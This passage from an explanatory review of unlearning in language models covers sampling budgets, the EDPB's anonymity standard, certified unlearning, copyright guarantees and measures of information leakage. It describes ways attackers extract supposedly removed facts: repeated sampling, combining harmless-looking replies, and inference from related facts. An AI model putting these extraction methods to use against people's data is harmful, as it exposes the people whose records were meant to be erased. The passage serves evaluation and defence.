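Having to choose a budget of attempts, k, is a weakness of this view as well as a practical difficulty. Without a cutoff such as top-p, a critic can make any model fail by raising k, and a developer can make most models pass by lowering it. A result such as "no leaks in 128 attempts" is useful only if there is reason to think an attacker would try about 128 times. Reisizadeh and colleagues report results for budgets from 1 to 128, so readers can choose a budget within that range, but an attacker with a script could easily make more than 128 attempts.

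### What European regulators mean by "insignificant"

For personal data in Europe, regulators make part of the choice. National data-protection authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the board when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Developers have a strong interest in the answer because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The board answered that December in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

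Under the EDPB's opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data went into its training. These are the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model, including probabilistically, and the likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, whether on purpose or by accident. An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Velli (2024), in a commentary on the opinion, points out that the board avoided an all-or-nothing rule and left authorities to judge each model on the developer's evidence.

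Under this wording, a clean greedy reply can't establish that a model is anonymous, because the wording covers people who deliberately try to extract data and methods that rely on chance. A low average can't establish it either, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for each person. A model with a leak@128 of 1% might leak each person's data 1% of the time, or it might always leak the data of one person in a hundred and never leak anyone else's.

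The EDPB says that an assessment should also consider direct access to the model, and that authorities may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. An authority may therefore expect more testing for a public model. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested, so a model that leaks nothing in a thousand draws from one prompt could still leak if the prompt is reworded. The board also wants developers to document who tested the model, how and with what results, along with measures of how likely it is that someone could identify a person.

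But the opinion gives no number for p, q or k. An authority could decide that a 1% chance of a leak in a thousand attempts is insignificant, or that one in a million is too high, and either decision would fit the text. The word "insignificant" comes from rulings of the EU's Court of Justice on whether someone could identify a person from data, and those rulings don't set a number of attempts either.

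The EDPB went into more detail in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026 for public consultation. The draft is about data in general, but in the 2024 opinion the board told authorities to take its anonymisation guidelines into account when they assess a model. The draft confirms that the likelihood of identification doesn't have to be zero. A method of identification can fall outside the assessment if it is impossible or illegal, or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. A few thousand scripted draws would hardly be disproportionate by that standard, but a billion draws from a large model might be, at least if the information is worth little.

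In the draft, the EDPB also lists rogue employees, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals among the people a developer may need to consider, depending on who could get hold of the data. It cautions developers against arguing that nobody would have a motive. A legal ban counts for less if there is good evidence that people ignore it, and a ban in a contract doesn't count as a legal ban. A developer who publishes a model under a licence that forbids extracting personal data would therefore still need technical protection.

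The board expects identification to become easier as technology improves and more information becomes available, and it recommends that organisations repeat their assessments. A budget that was realistic when a developer released a model may be too small a few years later, and the developer can't do much about that if the weights are already public.

The draft and the 2024 opinion don't directly address whether a company has complied with a request to erase someone's data. The EDPB says in the draft that it is not interpreting laws that require erasure, and the opinion is about whether a model is anonymous. Neither covers copyright or hazardous knowledge. Someone could reasonably apply the idea of an insignificant likelihood there, but the acceptable likelihood might be very different for a bus route, a chapter of a novel and a step in making a weapon.

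The draft does deal with lucky guesses. In one example, someone reads that green is a popular colour and infers that a man named Connor likes green. The inference is about Connor, but it doesn't make the original statement personal data, because it relies only on what is true of people in general. When no one can trace how someone reached an inference, the EDPB suggests producing the data again without the person's record and checking whether the same inference still works. If it does, the inference didn't depend on that person's data. For a language model, that would mean comparing it with one never trained on the person's record.

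## The view that removal means matching a model that never learned the material

A test with a budget of attempts counts every right answer as a leak, even a lucky guess. The EDPB's idea of producing data again without a person's record suggests a different standard, which is to compare the unlearned model with one that never trained on the material. If both give the new bus number in one reply out of a thousand, the news article made no difference, and the developer would gain nothing by deleting it and retraining from scratch. The unlearned model therefore only has to match the reference model's rate of right answers, which may be above zero.

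American copyright law treats coincidences in a similar way. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) cites a Supreme Court opinion that imagines two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other's work. Neither has copied, so both poems are original.

### How often a model guesses right

On TOFU, guessing accounts for much of the measured leakage. The table gives more of Reisizadeh and colleagues' results with temperature and top-p at 1.0, and includes the retrained model for comparison.

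| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 60.2% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |

The retrained model had no training data about the invented authors, yet it answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Many of the questions probably have only a few plausible answers. For example, a model can name one literary genre after another, and an author born in Tel Aviv is likely to have a Hebrew name. The classifier that scored the replies may also have marked some wrong answers as right.

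LoUK and BLUR-NPO both leaked less on average than the retrained model, so neither has excess leakage by that comparison. Both would still fail a standard that allowed no leaks in 128 attempts.

NPO also looks better when compared with the baseline. Training on the authors raised leakage at 128 attempts by 26.4 points, from 62.2% to 88.6%. NPO lowered it to 74.5%, which removed just over half of the increase. A model could produce most of the remaining leakage by guessing, so the raw figure of 74.5% makes NPO look like much more of a failure than it was.

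An average can match the reference even when individual answers don't. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model overall, but in 128 attempts it revealed that Ji-Yeon Park's books are about leadership, which the retrained model did not. A test of the usual answer can miss the same problem. When asked about the author born in Tel Aviv, with temperature and top-p at 0.2, the retrained model and the NPO model gave the same wrong name, so a tester would have seen a match, but with top-p at 1.0, only the NPO model gave the right name.

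RULE has by far the least leakage in the table, but on this view its score is too low, because a model that had never seen the authors would get far more answers right. The difference could matter if an attacker has a good idea of what such a model would say. Suppose a model that had never seen the authors would give several plausible bus numbers, including 669, about equally often. If the unlearned model gives all the others but never 669, the attacker has a reason to suspect that 669 is the answer.

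Guessing matters much less for long passages. Hayes and colleagues could extract 4.4% of the Enron passages but only 0.3% of the unseen emails. The gap remained wide when they lowered q from 90% to 10%, a setting that counts a passage as extractable even if an attacker would probably fail to get it. At 10%, the rate for unseen text was effectively zero until the budget passed 50,000 attempts. It stayed below 1% even at very large budgets, while the rate for the training emails was more than 5%.

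The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model is far less likely to produce a long passage by chance than a short number. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.5 will produce the whole passage less than once in a quadrillion draws. Even at 0.8 per token, which would be very predictable text, it will do so only about once in 70,000 draws. A model that picks a three-digit number at random from the thousand possible values will be right once in a thousand draws.

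Hayes and colleagues compared one model's results on two collections of email, rather than two models' results on the same text. The unseen emails came from a dataset for testing spam filters and may be more or less predictable than Enron's, so 0.3% is only a rough estimate of how often a model would guess an Enron passage it had not trained on. But the gap is large enough to support their conclusion that the matches on training text come almost entirely from memorisation. Matching the reference model is therefore nearly the same standard as never leaking when the material is a page of a novel, but the two standards can differ by more than 50 percentage points when it is a genre or a route number.

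### Turning the comparison into a guarantee

Comparing an unlearned model with a single retrained one has two problems. Training involves chance, for example in the initial weights and the order of the data, so two retrained models will leak at somewhat different rates. Retraining a large model is also the expense that unlearning is meant to avoid. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Reisizadeh and colleagues had retrained models for TOFU and MUSE, but not for the hazardous knowledge in WMDP.

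A mathematical guarantee avoids both problems, because it covers the whole range of models that training could produce and nobody has to train the reference. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a definition called (ε, δ)-unlearning, modelled on differential privacy. It requires two inequalities to hold for every set S of possible models:

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model in S) + δ

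P(reference model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model in S) + δ

S could be, for example, all the models that give 669 in more than a tenth of their replies. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, the unlearned model has exactly the same distribution as the reference, which retraining from scratch achieves.

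The same inequalities apply to the models' answers. Suppose the reference gives 669 with probability 0.001, ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001. The unlearned model's probability is then at most 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.0027. The second inequality sets a minimum of about 0.00036, so an unlearned model that never gave 669 would break the guarantee. In this example, a developer can't achieve both zero leakage and the required match with the reference.

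The δ term can allow a serious failure. If a developer follows a perfect procedure but releases the original model by mistake once in 100,000 times, the procedure still satisfies the definition with δ = 0.00001. In that one case, the released model still contains all the material. This risk may be acceptable for a bus number, but a company that handles many deletion requests would want a much smaller δ.

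The definition also doesn't require that the model still work. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* that a developer could trivially match a reference by replacing every model with random weights, so they also require good performance. Koloskova and colleagues mostly use a reference trained without the forget set and then put through the same unlearning procedure. That procedure may damage a model, so a close match with the reference doesn't guarantee a useful model either.

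An auditor also cannot confirm the guarantee from the weights alone, because it describes the procedure that produced them. Brimhall and colleagues cite research describing how a dishonest developer could train on the forget set and forge a record of having trained without it. An auditor therefore has to check how the developer made the model.

### Guarantees on the weights and on each answer

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the output of a computation. What repeated sampling can reveal depends on whether this guarantee covers the model's weights or each answer. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two approaches. In private training, the developer adds noise while the model learns, and the guarantee covers the finished weights. In private prediction, the developer trains the model normally and adds noise to each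 answer.

A guarantee on the weights covers any number of later samples. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, nothing someone does with a protected output can weaken its protection, unless they bring in the private data from another source. Sampling a million answers from the weights is post-processing, and so is training the model further on unrelated text. If the reference model would not output the number under such sampling or further training, the unlearned model is unlikely to either.

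The chance of at least one leak still grows with the number of attempts, although ε and δ don't, so this kind of guarantee can't protect a guessable number from automated repeated sampling. In the bus example, the reference has a 9.5% chance of giving 669 at least once in a hundred draws. With ε = 1, the unlearned model's chance is at most about 26%. After a thousand draws, the reference's chance is 63%. The first inequality then gives a useless limit above 100%, but applying the second to the event that no draw leaks gives a limit of about 86%.

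It gives a long passage much more protection. If the reference model would produce the passage once in a quadrillion draws, its chance of doing so in a million draws is one in a billion. The unlearned model's chance over the same million draws is at most slightly more than δ, or about one in 100,000. An attacker with a million attempts is therefore very unlikely to get the passage, and the developer didn't have to predict how many attempts the attacker would make.

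A guarantee on each answer weakens as the answers accumulate, a process called composition. Under the basic rule, the values of ε add up, so 100 answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 10. That allows a probability to grow by a factor of about 22,000. For an event that the reference would produce once in a thousand times, the limit is 22, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1. The total still grows under sharper rules, but more slowly.

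However, the number is still unlikely to appear in any of the 100 answers. With ε = 0.1 and no δ, the chance of 669 on one draw can rise only from 0.001 to about 0.0011. For independent draws from the same prompt, that raises the chance of seeing 669 at least once in 100 draws from 9.5% to about 10.5%. The combined ε is much larger because it has to cover everything an attacker could work out from all the answers together. For example, an attacker might notice that one number comes up slightly more often than it should, even though no single answer gives it away.

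Developers who rely on noisy answers therefore have to limit how many questions people can ask, as Brimhall and colleagues note. Sosnin and colleagues report that private prediction has tended to lose more accuracy than private training for the same level of privacy. Publishing the weights also removes the protection, because the noise is added only to the answers.

### Near access-freeness and what many answers reveal

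Vyas and colleagues designed a per-answer guarantee for copyright, called near access-freeness. It compares a model with a "safe" model trained without a particular work. If the guarantee allows a difference of b bits, then for any prompt,

P(model copies the work) ≤ 2ᵇ × P(safe model copies the work).

With b = 3, the chance of copying can be up to eight times as high as for the safe model. If a user puts the whole text in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will copy it too, so the guarantee doesn't prevent this copying. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a word processor isn't responsible for what people paste into it.

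One of their methods splits the training data in two so that each work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescale the results to add up to one. If the first model has memorised a poem and the second has never seen it, the second model's tiny probability determines the result. In their simplest example, each model reproduces a different memorised work half the time, but the combined model never reproduces either. If a work appears in up to m records, the developer splits the data into m + 1 parts, so at least one model has never seen it.

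Vyas and colleagues also tested a version that draws from an ordinary model and rejects any output to which the safe models assign a much lower probability than the ordinary model does. They added enough copies of two images to a standard image collection to make up about 2% of the training data. The ordinary model often reproduced these images. The filter rejected 3.5% of its outputs, and none of 2,000 filtered samples was a copy.

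For language models, they applied the combined method one token at a time. In their test with 350-million-parameter models, the allowance averaged 0.228 bits per token, while the uncertainty about the next token averaged 3.2 bits. Over a hundred tokens, the allowance adds up to about 23 bits and the uncertainty to more than 300, so a copied passage of that length would remain extremely unlikely. They call this calculation crude because the allowance varies from prompt to prompt.

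An allowance of 23 bits does not protect the bus number. Choosing among a thousand numbers takes only about 10 bits, so a model within the allowance could give the right one every time. Vyas and colleagues likewise distinguish copyright from privacy, because a few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe copyright but could reveal someone's medical diagnosis.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows the limits of a per-answer guarantee most clearly. It proves that, for any allowance above zero, a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set with more than 99% probability. The number of questions needed grows only polynomially as the training set grows and the allowance shrinks.

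For example, suppose a model answers each of a series of prompts with heads or tails. The safe model gives heads half the time. With an allowance of 0.1 bits, the other model can give heads 53.6% of the time if a certain binary digit of the training data is 1, and 46.4% of the time if it is 0. One answer reveals almost nothing, but after about a thousand answers to the same prompt, the user can be 99% sure of the digit and can use another prompt to learn the next digit. A tester who searched the answers for copied training text would find none.

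Nobody would build such a model by accident, so Cohen's proof shows that the guarantee permits this behavior but doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way. Cohen also describes some evidence from more realistic systems. In experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, attackers who could only send prompts reliably got a supposedly protected model to copy a chosen work. But their version of the protection differed from the original, so the result doesn't establish how well the original works.

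Cohen's alternative compares everything a user produces over a series of prompts with what the same user would have produced using a model trained without the work. He proved that differentially private training can meet this standard, because its guarantee covers the weights. A user's chance of copying any protected work is then at most roughly e^ε times the number of protected works in the data, times the chance that the user would have copied without access to them. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million, and Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical. The result also requires that each work, including its copies, parodies and other derivatives, appear in only one record.

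### Records and facts

That last requirement arises because these guarantees cover individual records rather than facts. A guarantee of (ε, δ) for any one record weakens to (mε, m × e^(mε) × δ) for a group of m records, a rule known as group privacy. Suppose a developer uses private training with ε = 0.1 per record. If ten articles mention the new bus number, ε for the number is 1, and its probability can be up to about 2.7 times what it would have been without the articles, plus a small amount for δ. If a hundred articles mention it, ε is 10 and the guarantee is vacuous.

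Certified unlearning avoids this problem if the developer can find all the articles, because (ε, δ)-unlearning covers the whole forget set at once. But if the developer misses one, the reference model will have trained on it too. The unlearned model could then give 669 in every reply and still match the reference. The same would happen if the retain set never mentioned the change but included a timetable from which the model could infer the number.

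Finding every relevant record in a large collection of web text is difficult. Brimhall and colleagues use the example of removing knowledge of weapons. Deleting every document that contains the word "weapon" would miss some relevant documents and delete harmless ones. A model may still be able to infer some of the knowledge from what remains.

Whether it is enough to match a model retrained without the material depends on the reason for removal. Someone who asks a company to erase a record has little to complain about if the retrained model would make the same inference without it. But a developer who wants to prevent misuse of hazardous knowledge needs the dangerous answer to be unavailable, even if the retrained model would also give it.

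Copyright falls somewhere in between. The law permits independent creation, but a model that learns a novel from a second copy hasn't created it independently. Cohen quotes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's criticism of near access-freeness, which is that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. Matching the reference model helps a developer only if that model had no access to the work.

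### What certified methods assume, and how large the models are

Retraining gives an exact match with the reference, and some methods reduce the computation it takes. Sosnin and colleagues describe SISA, which splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. When someone requests a deletion, the developer retrains only the model that used the record. But each model learns from less data, which can reduce performance. If the forget set is spread across all the parts, the developer has to retrain every model.

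Certified unlearning instead adjusts the existing model and proves a limit on how much the result can differ from the reference. Until recently, the proofs required assumptions that rarely hold for neural networks. Koloskova and colleagues explain that many methods work only for convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Others allow non-convex problems but require the training objective to change smoothly as the weights change. Most of these also need a numerical limit on how sharply the objective can change, which is hard to calculate for a modern network. One method assumes a single best set of weights.

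Koloskova and colleagues designed a method that needs none of these assumptions. In one version, they first shrink the weights if their overall size exceeds a set limit. This limits how far apart the original model and a model trained without the forget set can be. They then train the model further on the retain set only, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise to the weights at every step. The noise gradually hides the difference between the two starting points. Once the guarantee holds, they continue training without noise to restore accuracy. This last stage uses only retained data, so it counts as post-processing and doesn't weaken the guarantee.

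They tested the method on two small image classifiers, one with about 4,000 parameters and the other with about 20,000. They set ε to 1 and δ to 0.00001, and the forget set was a random tenth of the training data. In one run with the larger network, the noisy stage lasted 30 steps and reduced accuracy almost to zero, but ordinary training soon restored it. To reach 50% accuracy on the standard image set CIFAR-10, the method took 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch.

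A further experiment used ResNet-18, a larger image network already trained on public data. The researchers left most of it unchanged and applied unlearning only to three new layers at the end. The guarantee covered the whole model because the unchanged part had never been trained on the forget set. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of images, the method reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, while retraining took 34. Private training did not get above 20% in 50 passes, even with ε at 50, mainly because of group privacy, which required the guarantee to cover thousands of forgotten images at once.

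The language model in the TOFU experiments has about a billion parameters, roughly 50,000 times as many as the larger of the two small networks. Koloskova and colleagues warn that their method, like differential privacy in general, gets harder to use as the number of parameters grows. Freezing most of a language model would help only if the material to be forgotten was not in its original training data, a condition that excludes most cases developers care about.

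In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) review three families of methods that developers apply to language models. These are based on gradient ascent, on estimates of each training example's influence, and on changes to selected parts of a model. They conclude that none of these families makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They also consider that equivalence the minimum worthwhile defence against the misuse of hazardous knowledge, although a retrained model could still infer some of that knowledge from other data.

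### Why a bound on the average is weaker

Some researchers prove a weaker result that is easier to obtain. In *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, Dine and Furon (2026) use two simple statistical models, one of all the data and one of only the retain set, to estimate how a classifier's outputs would change if it had never trained on the forget set. They shift the classifier's outputs by the difference between the two models and prove limits on how far the result can be from the ideal retrained model. One limit depends on the retain-set model being closer to that ideal than the full-data model is, which a developer can check only in part.

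The distance in their proofs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over inputs. Dine and Furon say they don't guarantee privacy for individual examples. Suppose a model is meant to have forgotten a thousand people's phone numbers. It matches the reference exactly on 999 of them, but it gives the last person's number in 90% of replies, compared with 0.1% for the reference. The divergence for that person is about 2.3, but the average over all thousand is only 0.0023, which would look excellent in a report despite the leak.

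Hayes and colleagues found that such uneven protection is common in inexact unlearning. Most earlier tests applied a single rule to every example to decide whether a model had unlearned it or never seen it. Hayes and colleagues instead estimated how unlearned and retrained models would behave on each example, and based the decision on that. Their test was much better at telling the two kinds of model apart, both for ResNet-18 and for Google's language model PaLM 2, and it showed that methods that had looked good on average left many individual examples exposed.

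Unlearning could even harm people who hadn't asked for it. With two of the leading methods, more than half of the training examples outside the forget set became easier to identify as training data. Unlearning is difficult partly because a model unlearns some examples faster than others, so any single stopping point is too late for some and too early for others. The researchers tried a simple way of choosing a separate stopping point for each example, but it did not improve privacy. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning rules out these hidden failures, because it must hold for every forget set and every possible outcome.

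### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

Brimhall and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called computational unlearning, which they define as a game. An attacker chooses the training data, receives the trained model and chooses which records to remove. The developer then produces two models, one by unlearning and one by retraining, and presents them in random order for the attacker to tell apart. A method passes only if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. By comparison, a guarantee with ε = 1 lets an attacker who sees one of the two models identify it correctly up to about 73% of the time, even if δ is zero.

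They played the game with ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and four published unlearning methods. For randomly chosen forget sets, the attacker guessed right more than 60% of the time at every set size they tried. When the forget set was a whole category of images, the attacker was always right. One of the four methods was designed to give a certified guarantee, but in a test with 1,000 forgotten images the attacker identified its models every time, whatever the noise setting.

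Two simple measurements were enough to distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. On images from the forget set, unlearned models usually gave outputs much closer to the original model's than a retrained model did, so some influence of the training probably remained. Other unlearned models overcorrected, scoring lower on a test of whether an image had been in the training data than models that had never seen it. RULE's leak rate on TOFU similarly distinguishes it from the retrained model, whose rate is far higher.

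Brimhall and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can pass when training is random, as it is for neural networks. The attacker has the original model and knows the procedure, so they can run it themselves. They can then tell the two models apart, because their result will be identical to the unlearned model, while the retrained model almost certainly has different weights. The proof rules out several published methods, including some with certified guarantees, however well they remove information.

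Adding noise to the answers doesn't solve the problem. If the number of questions has no fixed limit, the noise has to hide almost all influence of the training data on every answer. The attacker can also choose to remove the entire training set, and the model would then have to be indistinguishable from an untrained one, and so equally useless. Brimhall and colleagues proved this only for noise added to answers, and the result doesn't necessarily apply to noise added during training.

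The game is a demanding test because the attacker has the original model. Someone with the original can ask it for the bus number and doesn't need to attack the unlearned one. Brimhall and colleagues accept that real attackers may have less information, and suggest that a sufficiently tight certified guarantee may be enough when the original isn't available. An attacker who wins the game learns only which of two models went through unlearning, which is evidence of an imperfect match but doesn't reveal the bus number.

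## The view that what counts is how much the attacker learns

On the fourth view of removal, a developer should judge success by comparing what the attacker knows before and after a whole series of questions, rather than by checking whether any single answer contains the removed material.

Suppose a model never writes 669, but one of its replies says that the bus to Hel used to be the 666 and another says that the company turned the last digit upside down. A tester who searches the replies for 669 finds nothing, yet an attacker who reads them now knows the number. A model that picks three-digit numbers at random will eventually produce 669, but an attacker who reads it learns nothing about the bus from it. Someone who has already seen the news article learns nothing from either model.

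This view suits a developer who wants to prevent misuse, because that developer cares about how much the model adds to what people can find elsewhere. It suits other purposes less well. For example, a person who has asked a company to erase their address may want it erased even if it also appears in an old phone book.

### Scoring the change in belief

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to work out forbidden knowledge from whatever the model outputs, and can partly succeed. Most safety tests check only for the forbidden output.

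To measure the second kind of success, they define impermissible information leakage, which compares the probability that the attacker gives to the right answer before and after questioning the model:

leakage = after × log₂(after / before).

With base-2 logarithms, information gained is measured in bits. An attacker who starts with a thousand equally likely bus numbers and becomes certain that the right one is 669 has gained about 10 bits. An attacker who learns only that the number begins with 66 still has ten candidates and has gained about 6.6 bits.

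The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final belief gives about 2.9 bits for the first and 0.03 for the second, which makes sense because the second attacker is still almost certainly wrong. The score also excludes misplaced confidence. If a model wrongly convinces an attacker that the new number is 668, the developer has no reason to mind, but this would count as a leak under mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

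Using questions from WMDP, Glukhov and colleagues found that an attacker could gain restricted knowledge from a filtered model even though no single reply was objectionable. This is evidence that checking replies one at a time can miss leaks. It doesn't measure how much unlearned models leak, because the experiments tested filters rather than unlearning.

### Limiting the total, and what it costs

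Glukhov and colleagues turn the score into a requirement that they call information censorship. The developer chooses a number of questions k, a leakage limit ε, and a range of beliefs that attackers might start with. The system meets the requirement if the expected leakage is at most ε, even for the worst of those beliefs and the worst choice of k questions.

Nobody can check every combination of k questions, but a limit on what each reply leaks provably limits the total. If each reply leaks at most ε, then k replies leak at most kε, plus a term for how far the replies depend on each other. The leaks add up, as they do for noisy answers under differential privacy. At 0.01 bits per reply, a thousand replies could leak 10 bits, which is enough to identify one bus number out of a thousand.

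The extra term accounts for replies that reveal nothing separately but a lot together. For example, one reply might give a random three-digit number, and another the last three digits of the sum of that number and the bus route. Neither is useful alone, but anyone who has both can recover the route by subtracting. The term is zero if the replies are independent given the true answer, or if the true answer completely determines them.

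Because the limit applies to an average, it allows rare but complete failures. A model that reveals the bus number with certainty in one reply out of a thousand, and nothing about it in the others, leaks just under 0.01 bits per reply. A developer who accepts that limit has in effect accepted a residual probability of 0.001.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a simple system that meets the requirement by returning the model's reply only some of the time and a blank otherwise. If the worst reply could leak 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, the system can return one reply in twenty. If that limit must cover a hundred questions, it can return only one in two thousand. An honest user who asks about the same topic gets blanks just as often.

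Cleverer systems may do better, but there is a limit to how much an honest user can learn from any system that meets the requirement. The limit is lowest when the user wants to know nearly the same thing as the attacker. For example, someone asking about the timetable to Hel would lose more than someone asking about the weather there.

### Maximal leakage

The score above depends on a particular question and a particular starting belief. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, proposed a measure that needs less information about the attacker. They were thinking of side channels, such as the timing of keystrokes sent over a network, which can help an eavesdropper guess a password. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an output can raise the chance of guessing a secret, or of guessing anything that depends on the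 secret. For a secret X and an output Y, they prove that it equals

L(X → Y) = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x).

To calculate it, one finds the highest probability that each possible output y would have under any possible secret x, adds up these probabilities, and takes the logarithm of the sum.

Suppose the secret is one of a thousand bus numbers, and the model gives the right one in 1% of replies and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. Each number is most likely to appear when it is the secret, with a probability of 0.01. The sum of these highest probabilities is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so the leakage is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Seeing one reply raises the attacker's chance of guessing the secret tenfold, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

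Two models with the same residual probability, p = 0.001, can leak very different amounts. The first model gives all thousand numbers equally often, so the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero, however many replies the attacker draws. The second gives the right number once in a thousand replies and refuses the rest of the time, so the sum is 1.999 and one reply leaks about 1 bit. Any number the second model gives must be the right one, so after a thousand draws the attacker has a 63% chance of knowing it.

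When the secrets are unrelated, leakage adds up exactly. A model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time leaks about 0.58 bits. Over ten unrelated questions, it leaks 5.8 bits, and the attacker's chance of getting all ten right rises from one in 1,024 to about one in 18.

Issa and colleagues prove that repeated replies about a single secret leak at most the sum of what each reply leaks alone, provided that the replies are independent given the secret. The total can be much less than that sum. For example, a second reply from the 75% model doesn't improve the attacker's chance of guessing the secret, because when the two replies disagree the attacker has to guess at random.

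In other cases the sum is close to the truth. Suppose a model has learned never to give the right number and picks evenly among the other 999. Each reply leaks only 0.0014 bits, so by the addition rule an attacker needs at least 6,900 replies to be certain which number is missing. The attacker actually needs about 7,500 on average, because all the other numbers must appear first.

The measure also applies when the attacker can make several guesses, for example at a login page. With a leak of 3.3 bits, the chance of being right within five guesses can rise at most tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%.

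To apply the formula to a real language model, a tester would have to know how the model would reply if the article had given each of the other 999 numbers. That would mean training a thousand versions of the model and applying the unlearning method to each.

### Related facts that give the answer away

A language model can also reveal a removed fact through other facts it still knows. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can work out that Fuji is a volcano. The paper proposes counting a fact as removed only if a capable judge, given everything the model still knows, would rate its inferability at or below a chosen level, γ.

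They tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each model, they picked 200 target facts that it knew. These came from YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts built largely from Wikipedia. They applied five unlearning methods in four configurations each, then asked the model about facts connected to each target by chains of up to three steps, and kept the ones it affirmed with enough confidence. A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, read only those facts and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the target. A method's score is the relative fall in this rating after unlearning, so 1 is complete success and 0 is no effect.

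In most configurations the score was at least 20% lower than in tests of the target fact alone, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. In one configuration, the score for NPO on the Qwen model fell from 0.39 to 0.24. Some of the larger percentage drops mean little because the method had barely worked to begin with. One drop of 74% was from 0.027 to 0.007.

Every configuration that scored above 0.6 on the stricter test also changed more than a quarter of the model's answers to nearby questions that it should have left alone. The best score without that much damage was 0.585, for NPO on the Llama model.

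In one case, unlearning left a model no longer confident that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner, so the judge inferred the connection. This inference is a reasonable guess, not a deduction, and how much such guesses should count depends on the judge. Wei and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. The judge sometimes missed inferences that took several steps, and the students sometimes missed links among 50 to 100 facts.

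There was no retrained model for comparison, but a model that had never read that Mount Fuji is a volcano would probably also infer it from the crater. This leak would therefore be acceptable on the third view but not on the fourth.

A developer can also try to remove the supporting facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, using two larger models and facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. The table gives their results for a version of NPO that also trains on the retain set. The forgetting column gives the average weakening of the known chains of facts that support each target, where a chain's strength is that of its weakest fact. The other columns give the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

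| Facts that the training targeted | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts unchanged | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.583 | 84.4% | 0.883 | 89.1% |

The selective method looks for the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every chain. For example, a model can work out that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because Arthur is the father of both, and removing one of the two facts about Arthur is enough to prevent this. The method worked well on Qwen but only moderately on Gemma.

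The method can't break a chain that the search missed, and the search found no valid chain for 7% of the targets on Gemma and 4% on Qwen. Forgetting also got worse as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

Newer benchmarks have begun to include such chains. *GONE* (2026) tests chains of two and three steps, and also tests whether the model keeps unrelated facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* covers several logical forms of multi-step inference.

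### What the attacker already knows

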